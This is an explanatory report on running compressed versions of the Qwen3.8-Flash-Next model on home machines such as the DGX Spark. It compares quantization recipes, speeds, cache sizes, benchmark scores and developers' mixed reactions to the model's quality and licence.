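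The conversion seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. RadixArk reports 97.27% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 97.12–97.50% for three runs at full precision. On the harder AIME 2026 competition problems, the compressed model was correct in 98.75% of 240 attempts and the original in all of them. RadixArk warns that the full-precision scores come from an earlier revision of the model, and that the compressed version tends to write more on long agent tasks.

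Nvidia (2026) tested its own NVFP4 version, which has the same 4-bit experts and 8-bit table, against Qwen's FP8 release. NVFP4 scored higher on five of nine benchmarks and lower on four, with no gap above 2.5 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, NVFP4 scored 82.9 and FP8 scored 83.3. These results are the best evidence that 4-bit experts are good enough for agents, but Nvidia ran the tests on data-center chips, the only hardware it lists for this version.

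### Two machines with SGLang

The day after the release, pocharlies completed *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang*. The recipe connects two Sparks with a direct 200-gigabit cable and splits each layer's calculations between them. Each machine holds about 74 GiB of weights, which leaves room for long contexts.

In a 30-minute test, the pair generated 41–42 tokens per second for one user and a combined average of 153 for eight. MTP produced about 2.3 tokens per pass. A new 72,000-token prompt took 29 seconds to process.

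The main choice is between more simultaneous users and a larger cache. On each machine, the Gated DeltaNet state for one more request takes about 0.5 GB, the same memory as 40,000 tokens of KV cache. The table shows the settings that pocharlies tried.

| Simultaneous requests | Cache in tokens | Total tokens/s | Tokens/s per request | Memory left per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 365,000 | 153 | 19.7 | 24 GB |
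| 16 | 737,000 | 160 | 10.2 | 11 GB |
| 6 | 1.02 million | 124 | 22.8 | 15 GB |
| 8 (recommended) | 1.37 million | – | – | 7 GB |
| 8 (not recommended) | 1.70 million | – | – | 2 GB |

Going from 8 to 16 users raises total speed by only 5% and halves each user's speed. The recommended setting can hold five conversations of the full 262,144 tokens each, but pocharlies gives no speed for it. The figure of 153 tokens per second is for the setting with the smallest cache.

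Much of the work went into keeping the machines from running out of memory. When SGLang first starts, it compiles code for the chip, running one job per processor core by default. A single job can take 7.7 GB, and 20 at once used up the machine's memory, which compilation shares with the model. The recipe limits compilation to one job at a time. It also changes a check in SGLang that restricted a working attention routine to data-center Blackwell chips, because the routines it allowed on the GB10 crashed.

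Pocharlies decided against vLLM, mainly because it could not load RadixArk's checkpoint at the time. The alternative was Qwen's FP8 release, but it needs 86.4 GiB per machine, and the extra 12 GiB would have used up the safety margin. The official vLLM instructions also covered only single servers, so nobody had tested the model across two linked Sparks.

The main objection soon stopped applying. In the forum thread *Qwen3.8-Flash-FP8 dual sparks*, a user ran RadixArk's checkpoint in vLLM on two Sparks and measured 37.6 tokens per second with a short context and 35.1 after another 8,192 tokens. A different test prompt could explain the small gap from SGLang's speed. With four users, total speed was 85.2 tokens per second with the short context but only 36.9 with the longer one. One user's long prompt probably delayed the others' answers, which is the reason pocharlies gives for processing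 prompts in chunks of 2,048 tokens.

### One machine with the table on the SSD

About a week after the release, a community patch let vLLM read the n-gram table from the SSD through memory mapping. Only the other 84 GB of RadixArk's checkpoint then has to stay in memory. A developer called blazux built a single-machine recipe on this patch. Morishige, in *I compared Qwen3 8B and GLM Z1 9B Flash across 4 configurations*, tested it in early September. (The machine-translated title gets the names wrong; the models are Flash-Next, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash.)

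The model used 79.4 GiB, leaving room for a cache of 645,945 tokens at 16 bits. It generated 28.0 tokens per second with MTP and 17.5 without. It processed a 200,000-token prompt in 101 seconds, or nearly 2,000 tokens per second, so reading the table from the SSD doesn't seem to slow prefill much. Startup took over 14 minutes.

The recipe also has a hybrid mode, which stores the layers outside the experts at 8 bits instead of 16. lesj0610, who made a similar version, calculated that this reduces the weights read for each token from 9.95 to 6.13 GB. A Spark reads 273 GB per second, according to *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark*, a forum thread about an older model, so the speed limit without MTP rises from 27 to 45 tokens per second. Morishige measured a smaller gain with MTP, where the hybrid mode reached 32.4 tokens per second, 16% more than the normal mode. The cache also grew to 777,742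 tokens.

The evidence on the hybrid mode's accuracy is thin but mostly favourable. lesj0610's version has the same GSM8K score as RadixArk's. According to a forum user, blazux reported that both modes scored 45 out of 51 on an agent test. A test of that size could easily miss a loss of two or three tasks. Morishige saw the hybrid mode fail one more Japanese writing task than the normal mode, but ran the comparison once and drew no conclusion.

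In normal mode, Flash-Next passed all nine automatically scored Japanese tasks and fixed a faulty code repository. It failed with `tool_choice=required`, a setting that many agent programs can send to make the model call a tool. The server accepted the setting, but the answer contained no tool call. Morishige had not determined whether the model or the software that reads its output was at fault. The other three setups in the comparison followed the instruction.

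In one long conversation, the model also used its full limit of 8,192 tokens on reasoning and returned an empty answer, and its next two answers were empty too. Morishige could not reproduce this in 20 further runs. When it happens, resending the request works better than raising the limit, because otherwise the empty answer stays in the conversation and affects later ones.

The smaller Qwen3.8-27B serves several simultaneous users faster than Flash-Next on the Spark. With eight requests at once, it generated 136 tokens per second in total, while Flash-Next generated 103 without MTP and 92 with it.

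### MiaAI-Lab's larger cache

MiaAI-Lab's recipe also runs in vLLM on one Spark and compresses more. The forum thread *(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark* reports about 37 tokens per second for one user and up to 86 in total for four. The default profile, measured on September 5, has a cache of 992,584 tokens, enough for nearly four full-length conversations.

The larger cache comes mostly from storing its values at 8 bits. With the same memory target and 512,000-token contexts, the recipe's cache held 796,196 tokens at 16 bits and 1,431,164 at 8 bits. MiaAI-Lab moved away from the largest caches because they left only 6.9–8.8 GiB free, close to the point where the graphics driver starts refusing memory requests. The default profile left at least 12.8 GiB free during two and a half hours of coding work.

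MiaAI-Lab also tested whether the model could find a fact hidden near the beginning, middle or end of a long text. With a context limit of 512,000 tokens, it succeeded in 15 of 20 tests with the 8-bit cache. With a 16-bit cache, it succeeded in 12 of 14 tests under one memory setting and all three under another. The difference could easily be due to chance. The cache probably did not cause every failure, because 512,000 tokens is twice the model's normal limit and Qwen's own retrieval scores drop sharply at that length. The thread has no retrieval scores for the default profile, which stays within the normal limit.

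Outside measurements show less of a speed advantage for MiaAI-Lab's recipe. sdworld's *Qwen3.8-Next SDnvfp2*, the page for a competing recipe, lists it at 31.3 tokens per second on short prose, slightly below Morishige's figure for the blazux hybrid mode, although the prompts differed. Prefill times are also close. MiaAI-Lab processed a 128K prompt in 59 seconds with its faster setting, and Morishige took 63 seconds on one of about the same length with blazux's recipe. On these figures, MiaAI-Lab's clearest advantage is its cache size.

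### Complaints about answer quality

Three users in the MiaAI-Lab thread preferred blazux's recipe because they found its answers better. One called MiaAI-Lab's speed "brilliant" but thought compression had damaged the model "quite a lot". Another, who uses the model for coding, browsing and long agent tasks, ranked blazux's normal mode first, the hybrid mode second and MiaAI-Lab last. This user described the ranking as personal experience rather than a benchmark. A third found that the hybrid mode held up better in long agent sessions than versions with an 8-bit cache.

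Their agreement is some evidence, and heavier compression is a plausible cause. But they all knew which recipe they were running, and the later ones had read the earlier complaints. None of them published answers to the same prompts, and nobody in the thread ran both recipes through the same test.

The available scores show no serious damage on short tasks. In sdworld's tests, MiaAI-Lab's version scored 99.3% on 300 GSM8K problems and 146 of 176 points on a tool-use test. But short mathematics problems would not reveal a fault that appears only after an hour of agent work, so the scores don't refute the complaints.

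MiaAI-Lab's n-gram table is an unlikely cause. By sdworld's figures, it takes up 27 GB, about half as much as RadixArk's, which implies roughly 4 bits per value. Atomic Chat's and qtum's tests of GGUF files found little or no harm from compressing the table to between 4 and 6 bits. The 8-bit cache is a more plausible cause because its errors could matter more in long conversations. Users can test this by running MiaAI-Lab's recipe with a 16-bit cache, which still holds 736,837 tokens. If the same agent tasks go better with that setting, the cache is to blame; otherwise, the other compressed layers are worth checking.

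### Later recipes

sdworld's own recipe, measured on September 6, stores the experts at 2 bits. It reached 45.8 tokens per second for one user, compared with 31.3 for MiaAI-Lab's on the same day with the same prompts. With four users the advantage almost disappears, at 23.5 and 22.6 tokens per second each. The 2-bit version got nine of the 300 GSM8K problems wrong, while MiaAI-Lab's got two wrong. It scored two points more on the tool-use test. This suggests a small loss in mathematics, on a test too easy to show what happens with harder problems.

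MagneticLab's version has 4-bit experts, 16-bit attention layers and a 4-bit table on the SSD. MagneticLab credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the quantization and the measurements. Without MTP, the version generated 16.9 tokens per second for one user and 87.2 in total for eight.

MagneticLab advises against MTP because it brought no speedup in a controlled comparison. The model generated 15.9 tokens per second with three drafted tokens and 16.1 without MTP. An earlier measurement had shown a 26% gain, but it compared runs with different amounts of data already cached in memory. The advice probably applies only to MagneticLab's setup, since Morishige measured a 60% gain on the same kind of machine.

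The amount of data read also suggests that MTP should help. Of the 9.95 GB that lesj0610 calculated for each token, the selected experts account for only about 1.3 GB, and the rest is the same for every token. Checking two drafted tokens along with the latest one would require reading at most about 12.6 GB, or 27% more. Even two tokens per pass would more than offset the extra reading, unless drafting or table lookups take up the time saved.

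MagneticLab's other tests are more widely useful. Speed dropped by about a quarter after many restarts, and rebooting the machine restored it. Forcing the whole table to stay in memory reduced the combined speed for eight users from 52.9 to 42.0 tokens per second, because this left too little room for other data. The reasoning setting had a larger effect than any of these. On one agent prompt, the model took 189 seconds at low effort and 620 at the highest, and its answers were coherent both times.

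| Single-Spark recipe | Experts | N-gram table | Tokens/s for one user | Cache in tokens | Who measured the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blazux, normal | 4-bit | 8-bit, on SSD | 28.0 | 645,945 | Morishige |
| blazux, hybrid | 4-bit | 8-bit, on SSD | 32.4 | 777,742 | Morishige |
| MiaAI-Lab | 4-bit | about 4-bit, on SSD | 31.3–37 | 992,584 | sdworld; MiaAI-Lab |
| MagneticLab, without MTP | 4-bit | 4-bit, on SSD | 16.9 | 411,496 | MagneticLab |
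| SDnvfp2 | 2-bit | 4-bit | 45.8 | – | sdworld |

A user in the MiaAI-Lab thread says three other recipes are faster, from azampatti, albond and a project called HashK-PLE, but gives no measurements. The user had left them out of the ranking to focus on recipes with the largest usable contexts.

### GGUF files on one Spark

For people who own only one Spark, pocharlies suggests Unsloth's GGUF files, which are the simpler option. The 93.7 GB UD-IQ4_XS fits entirely in memory and needs only llama.cpp, while blazux's recipe needed nine community patches to vLLM when Morishige tested it. Neither pocharlies nor Morishige gives a speed for GGUF files on a Spark.

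Sleeping Robots measured about 20 tokens per second on Strix Halo without MTP, using Atomic Chat's 92.9 GB file. The Spark's rated memory bandwidth is about 7% higher, at 273 GB/s compared with 256. At the same efficiency, it would therefore reach roughly 21 tokens per second, more than the 17.5 of blazux's normal mode without MTP. The Spark might fall short of that estimate, because llama.cpp's developers had not yet begun optimizing the model's code when Morishige wrote.

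Nobody has directly compared the accuracy of the two kinds of file. The closest comparison is on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the 1-bit file that Unsloth released in November, made with version 3.1 of its method, scored 68.3%. Unsloth's announcement gave no baseline, but the score is 15 points below Nvidia's FP8 score of 83.3%. Different test programs and settings may explain part of that gap, but it is much wider than the 4.7-point gap on DeepSWE. Spark owners don't have to accept that loss, because the machine has room for a 4-bit GGUF file.

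## How developers received the model

In independent tests, the full Flash-Next model outperformed Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that many people already ran at home. Some users of compressed versions also found Flash-Next smarter than the 27B model, but others complained of careless errors, long self-correction and insecure code.

### Hopes before the release

On August 25, people's reactions depended largely on how much memory they had. In garo-pro's Hacker News thread, one commenter wrote that there was "finally, a reason to own" a 128 GB Strix Halo or DGX Spark machine. The commenter said no available model had previously beaten Qwen's 27B or Google's Gemma 31B, which both fit comfortably in 64 GB. Those two models run slowly on machines with modest memory bandwidth because they are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Two other Strix Halo owners called the 27B model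 a struggle or too slow. One of them still preferred the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has only 3 billion active parameters.

Owners of smaller machines, one with a 64 GB Mac and another with a 32 GB RTX 5090, had hoped for a successor to that 35B model. Requests for a smaller model continued after the release. On the launch site Product Hunt, a user whose comment was copied by hunted.space praised the number of active parameters but said that "125B total is what kills it for local" and asked for a version with 35 to 40 billion parameters. In *can you please make a 39b dense model*, a Hugging Face user asked for the largest dense model that would fit on a 5090.

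On Nvidia's developer forum, the first post called the model "perfect for sparks", but some readers didn't believe the reported size. One expected 35 billion parameters, because Qwen had used the name "Flash" for its 35B models in the two previous series. Another had been sure Qwen would replace its 397-billion-parameter model. This user doubted that Flash-Next could displace DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open model that Spark owners already liked, but thought many people might choose Flash-Next for its speed and lower memory use.

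Hacker News commenters also warned about quality. One described Qwen's "Next" models as "usually undercooked" but useful for checking that software supports a new design. Another pointed out that Qwen had presented the release as a way to prepare for Qwen4. Neither had seen the benchmark scores, which Qwen published the next day. Those scores encouraged people to judge the preview as a finished model.

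### The square-root rule

Several commenters tried to predict how good the model would be from its size. One cited a rule of thumb for comparing a mixture of experts with a dense model:

equivalent dense size ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters)

A model's total parameter count limits how much it can store, and its active parameter count limits how much it can compute for each token. The rule takes the geometric mean of the two as a compromise. For Flash-Next, it gives √(125 × 6), or about 27 billion, and the commenter doubted that the match with Qwen3.8-27B was a coincidence. Another commenter made the same prediction from experience with the Qwen3.5 series, in which a model with 122 billion total and 10 billion active parameters scored slightly higher than the 27B. The rule also fits that result, since it gives about 35 billion for the larger model.

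Two sets of scores can test the prediction for Flash-Next. Qwen's model card, which Unsloth reproduces, compares Flash-Next with Claude Opus 4.6, whose size is not public, and three models of known size on up to 12 language tests. The other set comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests. The index combines ten of these tests, covering office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives the score for Flash-Next, and its *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives the scores for the two models named in the title. All three scores are from version 4.3 of the index.

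| Model | Total and active parameters | Dense size by the rule | Qwen's language tests on which Flash-Next leads it | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 and 6 billion | 27 billion | – | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion, all active | 27 billion | 12 of 12 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 284 and 13 billion | 61 billion | 9 of 11 | 35 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 397 and 17 billion | 82 billion | 12 of 12 | – |

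Flash-Next beats the 27B model on every language test, with a median lead of 4.5 points. Under the rule, it would tie with the 27B and lose to the other two. That predicted tie was nearly right for SWE-bench Pro, LiveCodeBench and the instruction-following test IFBench, where the lead is under two points, but far off for DeepSWE and JobBench, where the leads are 16.5 and 22.3 points.

The Intelligence Index supports Qwen's ranking. A six-point gap is substantial, since the 27B model's score falls by the same amount when its reasoning effort drops from the highest level to medium.

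The rule also fails for models without the new architecture. The 27B beats Qwen3.7-Plus on nine of Qwen's 12 tests, although by the rule Plus is three times its size. Improvements in training between the two series evidently mattered more than parameter counts. The rule may still be useful for comparing models from the same series, as with Qwen3.5, but it is no basis for expecting a new model to match an older one. Counting Flash-Next's n-gram table would raise the estimate to 32 billion, but commenters had no earlier models with such a table to check whether it should count in full.

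Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can't be compared. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model". A commenter in anana_'s thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* noted that it beat every open model with 40 to 150 billion parameters, the class that Flash-Next joined nine days later. The 27B scores 34 on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Comparing Flash-Next's 40 with the 27B's August score of 52 would therefore wrongly suggest that Flash-Next was much worse.

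### What independent tests found

Flash-Next did best on agent work. Artificial Analysis scored it at 56% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can operate business software, compared with 32% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort. Flash-Next also led on command-line tasks, 25% to 5%. Sonnet 5 was slightly ahead on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and on a set of physics problems.

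Flash-Next is weak on factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones, and leaves the score unchanged for refusals. Flash-Next scores −10 and Sonnet 5 scores −4, so both give more wrong answers than right ones. This is a reason for home users to let the model search the web or read source documents, whichever model file they use.

The model also writes a lot, averaging 108,000 output tokens per task in the index, 72,000 of them for reasoning. Sonnet 5 averaged 44,000, with 28,000 for reasoning. Alibaba's price is so low that the average task still cost only $0.37, compared with $1.79 for Sonnet 5. But on a Strix Halo machine at home, generating 108,000 tokens would take an hour and a half at 20 tokens per second, a typical speed without multi-token prediction.

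Arena, a site that ranks models by how well people do with them on their own tasks, published results from more than 8,700 agent sessions on August 31. Its main measure, "net improvement", is its estimate of how much the choice of model improves an agent's performance. Flash-Next scored +2.4%, ranking 24th overall and seventh among open models. DeepSeek V4 Flash was just ahead at +3%. Arena's posts give no margin of error, so the order of the two is uncertain.

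| Signal in Arena's sessions | Flash-Next |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | +12.3% |
| Recovery from failed commands | +2.9% |
| Praise compared with complaints | −1.6% |
| Steerability | −1.1% |

Arena reports no problem with invented tool calls. If that counts as zero, the five signals average 2.5%, almost exactly the overall score, so the model's rank comes mainly from finishing tasks. People complained slightly more than expected from the task results, and the model was a little harder to direct. On the positive side, one forum user who preferred the model to a DeepSeek variant said it "just seems to work its way around problems".

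### Willison's pelicans

Simon Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text-based image format. On release day, he ran this test on Unsloth's "1-bit" and "2-bit" files on a DGX Spark. He tried the 1-bit file at four levels of reasoning effort and liked none of the results as much as an earlier drawing by the 27B model. He thought the quantization might be the cause. His favourite came from the 2-bit file at the highest effort and showed a white pelican on a red bicycle with a fish in the basket, on a sandy path between green hills.

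Each run samples different tokens, so the same file could produce a good pelican and a bad one, and the better drawing doesn't show that the larger file is better. Both files did write working drawing code within hours of the release. Willison could also have used one of Unsloth's larger, more accurate files, since a Spark has room for it.

Another early user tried a more ambitious task with the 1-bit file on a 128 GB Strix Halo machine. The model produced a playable clone of the arcade game Asteroids from one prompt. This took two hours, and the model repeatedly rechecked things it had already fixed.

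### Small errors and long corrections

A user on the model's Hugging Face page described the same behavior after several days with an NVFP4 version on a DGX Spark. The user said the model planned the structure of a project well but made so many small mistakes that it took longer to finish. It would write the same meta tag twice in a simple web page and notice afterwards. It left placeholder lines in style sheets and had to go back to them. It sometimes spent ten minutes reasoning about whether it had misspelled a correctly spelled word.

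The user blamed the small number of active parameters and thought 10 or 12 billion would avoid most errors. The main evidence was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active, had shown the same problem at full precision. That makes it less likely that compression is the only cause. But the two models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of active parameters.

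A user in the same discussion reported comparing Flash-Next with the 27B model on writing TypeScript unit tests for an API. Flash-Next wrote 24 tests, of which six failed, and it confused some of the data types. The 27B model made no mistakes. The user had only tried the 1-bit version of Flash-Next and did not give the precision of the 27B. The six failures may also have come from a single mistake, because one misunderstood type can break every test that depends on it.

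MindStudio's *Qwen 3.8 27B vs Flash Next* describes a longer trial by an enthusiast with four RTX 3090 cards. The 27B finished a two-day coding session that Flash-Next could not complete. The 27B ran at 16 bits and Flash-Next at 4 bits, so the trial is weak evidence of which model is better at equal precision. It is more useful for deciding what to run on that computer. The four cards have 96 GB of graphics memory in total, enough for the 27B uncompressed but not for Flash-Next at anything close to full precision.

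Others preferred Flash-Next. In reply to the request for a 39B model, a Hugging Face user recommended Unsloth's 4-bit UD-IQ4_XS on a PC with an RTX 5090 and 60 GB of RAM, and said it already delivered "more intelligence" than the 27B. An early Strix Halo tester found Flash-Next better and faster. Neither published a test. In the rapid-mlx comparison on a Mac, with both models at 4 bits and reasoning off, the two models scored similarly.

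These reports conflict less than they seem to. The clearest failures involve a 1-bit file or a 4-bit file compared with an uncompressed rival, while the praise comes mostly from people using about four bits or more. Compression damage would produce this pattern. But the evidence comes from a handful of people who chose to write about their experience and knew which model they were using, and people whose model works have less reason to open a discussion about it.

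### The complaint about security

A developer with two DGX Sparks gave the harshest verdict, in the forum thread *(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark*. The user wrote that Flash-Next consistently produced twice as much code as DeepSeek and three times as many security flaws, and that the code was either more elegant and properly layered or bloated, depending on taste. The user found Flash-Next better than the 27B in some ways and worse in others, and said DeepSeek V4 Flash beat it "handily". The user had stopped using Flash-Next and did not intend to go back.

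On those numbers, each line of Flash-Next's code would be 50% more likely to contain a flaw, and the rest of the difference would come from Flash-Next writing more lines. The user doesn't say how the flaws were found or counted, or which version of either model produced them. Two Sparks have enough memory for the official 8-bit weights, so the user may not have been running a heavily compressed file.

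None of the independent evaluations covers secure coding. Arena's sessions and the coding benchmarks mostly measure whether the model completed the task, and a program can pass its tests and still contain a serious vulnerability. The complaint is a good reason to review code the model writes, but it is weak evidence for ranking the model against DeepSeek until someone runs both on the same security test.

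### Which complaints concern the model itself

The long reasoning comes from the model itself. Artificial Analysis counted 72,000 reasoning tokens per task when it tested the model through a paid online service, which doesn't use home users' compressed files. The 27B model was also unusually verbose in its tests, which suggests that the verbosity comes from the Qwen3.8 series more than from the new architecture. The factual errors also come from the model, given its negative AA-Omniscience score. Compression may make both problems worse.

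| Complaint | Evidence without home compression |
|---|---|
| Very long reasoning | Strong: 72,000 reasoning tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests |
| Wrong facts | Strong: −10 on AA-Omniscience |
| Hard to direct | Weak: −1.1% for steerability in Arena's sessions |
| Many small coding errors | Indirect: one user saw them in an older Qwen model at 16 bits |
| Security flaws | None either way |

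The most important open question is what causes the small coding errors, because the answer would help show whether a larger file would reduce them. Qwen's high coding scores don't rule out such errors, since an agent can make several mistakes, correct them all and still pass, which is roughly what the first Hugging Face user described. A tester could look for the cause by giving the same programming tasks to the hosted model and to a compressed file, then counting the errors in both the first draft and the final result.

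### An attack on the design

One critic rejected the model without reporting any use of it. In a long Hugging Face post headed "La Grande Illusion de 360 Go", the critic argued from the configuration file that Flash-Next really has about 4 billion active parameters, that its 512 small experts per layer are padding, and that the n-gram table lets it pass benchmarks by looking up memorized phrases. The critic also claimed that a dense 7B model with the same table would be smarter. Other users dismissed the post as AI-written and mostly did not address its calculation.

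The calculation is wrong, because the selected experts, the attention layers and the output matrix total about 5.9 billion active parameters. The table also can't explain the scores. Adding such a table to Qwen's smaller test models raised the benchmark average by only 2.5 points, and a table indexed by two or three tokens has no obvious way to store the solution to a long agent task. The critic offers no test of the proposed 7B model.

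A more reasonable version of the objection is that the experts take up a lot of memory for a model that computes with 6 billion parameters at a time, and someone with a fast 32 GB card may do better with a dense model that fits on it. This was the argument behind the request for a 39B model.

### The licence

Flash-Next's licence is more restrictive than that of the 27B, the model people most often compared it with. Qwen released the 27B under the standard Apache 2.0 licence and the much larger Qwen3.8-Max under a custom one, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Although Flash-Next is aimed at developers, it uses the Qwen Community License, and LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, marks its commercial use as "restricted".

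Individual users seem to have cared little about the license conditions. In the Hugging Face and Nvidia forum discussions, they argued about errors, memory and speed. This is understandable, since the conditions apply mainly to companies that sell access to the model or offer an AI work assistant.

Hosting companies may have been more cautious. On November 18, LLM Reference listed one provider for Flash-Next, FlexAI. Late that month, Artificial Analysis listed ten for the 27B. One possible reason is that hosts needed a separate licence from Qwen, but they also had to support a new architecture for a model that its developer called experimental. The two sites also may not track the same companies. With fewer hosts, home users have fewer places to try the full model cheaply before buying hardware for a compressed one.

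### Downloads and later interest

By August 28, two days after the release, Unsloth's download page showed 4,354 downloads. One person may account for several of these, as Willison did by trying several sizes, but the users who described their results in public are still a tiny fraction of those who downloaded the files. Interest outside the local-AI community was modest. On Product Hunt, the model finished 15th on August 27, with 107 votes and four comments.

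Most of the detailed user reports date from the first two weeks. By the second half of October, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* included competing models but not Flash-Next. It listed DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash with a net improvement of +5.13%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash with +2.54% at six cents a task. Arena's August score for Flash-Next was close to MiMo's, but the two scores come from different periods and may be based on comparisons with different models.

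Developers continued to use the 27B model. On November 3, Willison published an article about using it on his laptop to interpret the weights of other models. Unsloth also continued to support Flash-Next and included it in that month's update to its compression method. The people who had asked for a smaller model waited until December, when Qwen released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which had the new architecture and the same parameter counts as the model they had wanted replaced.
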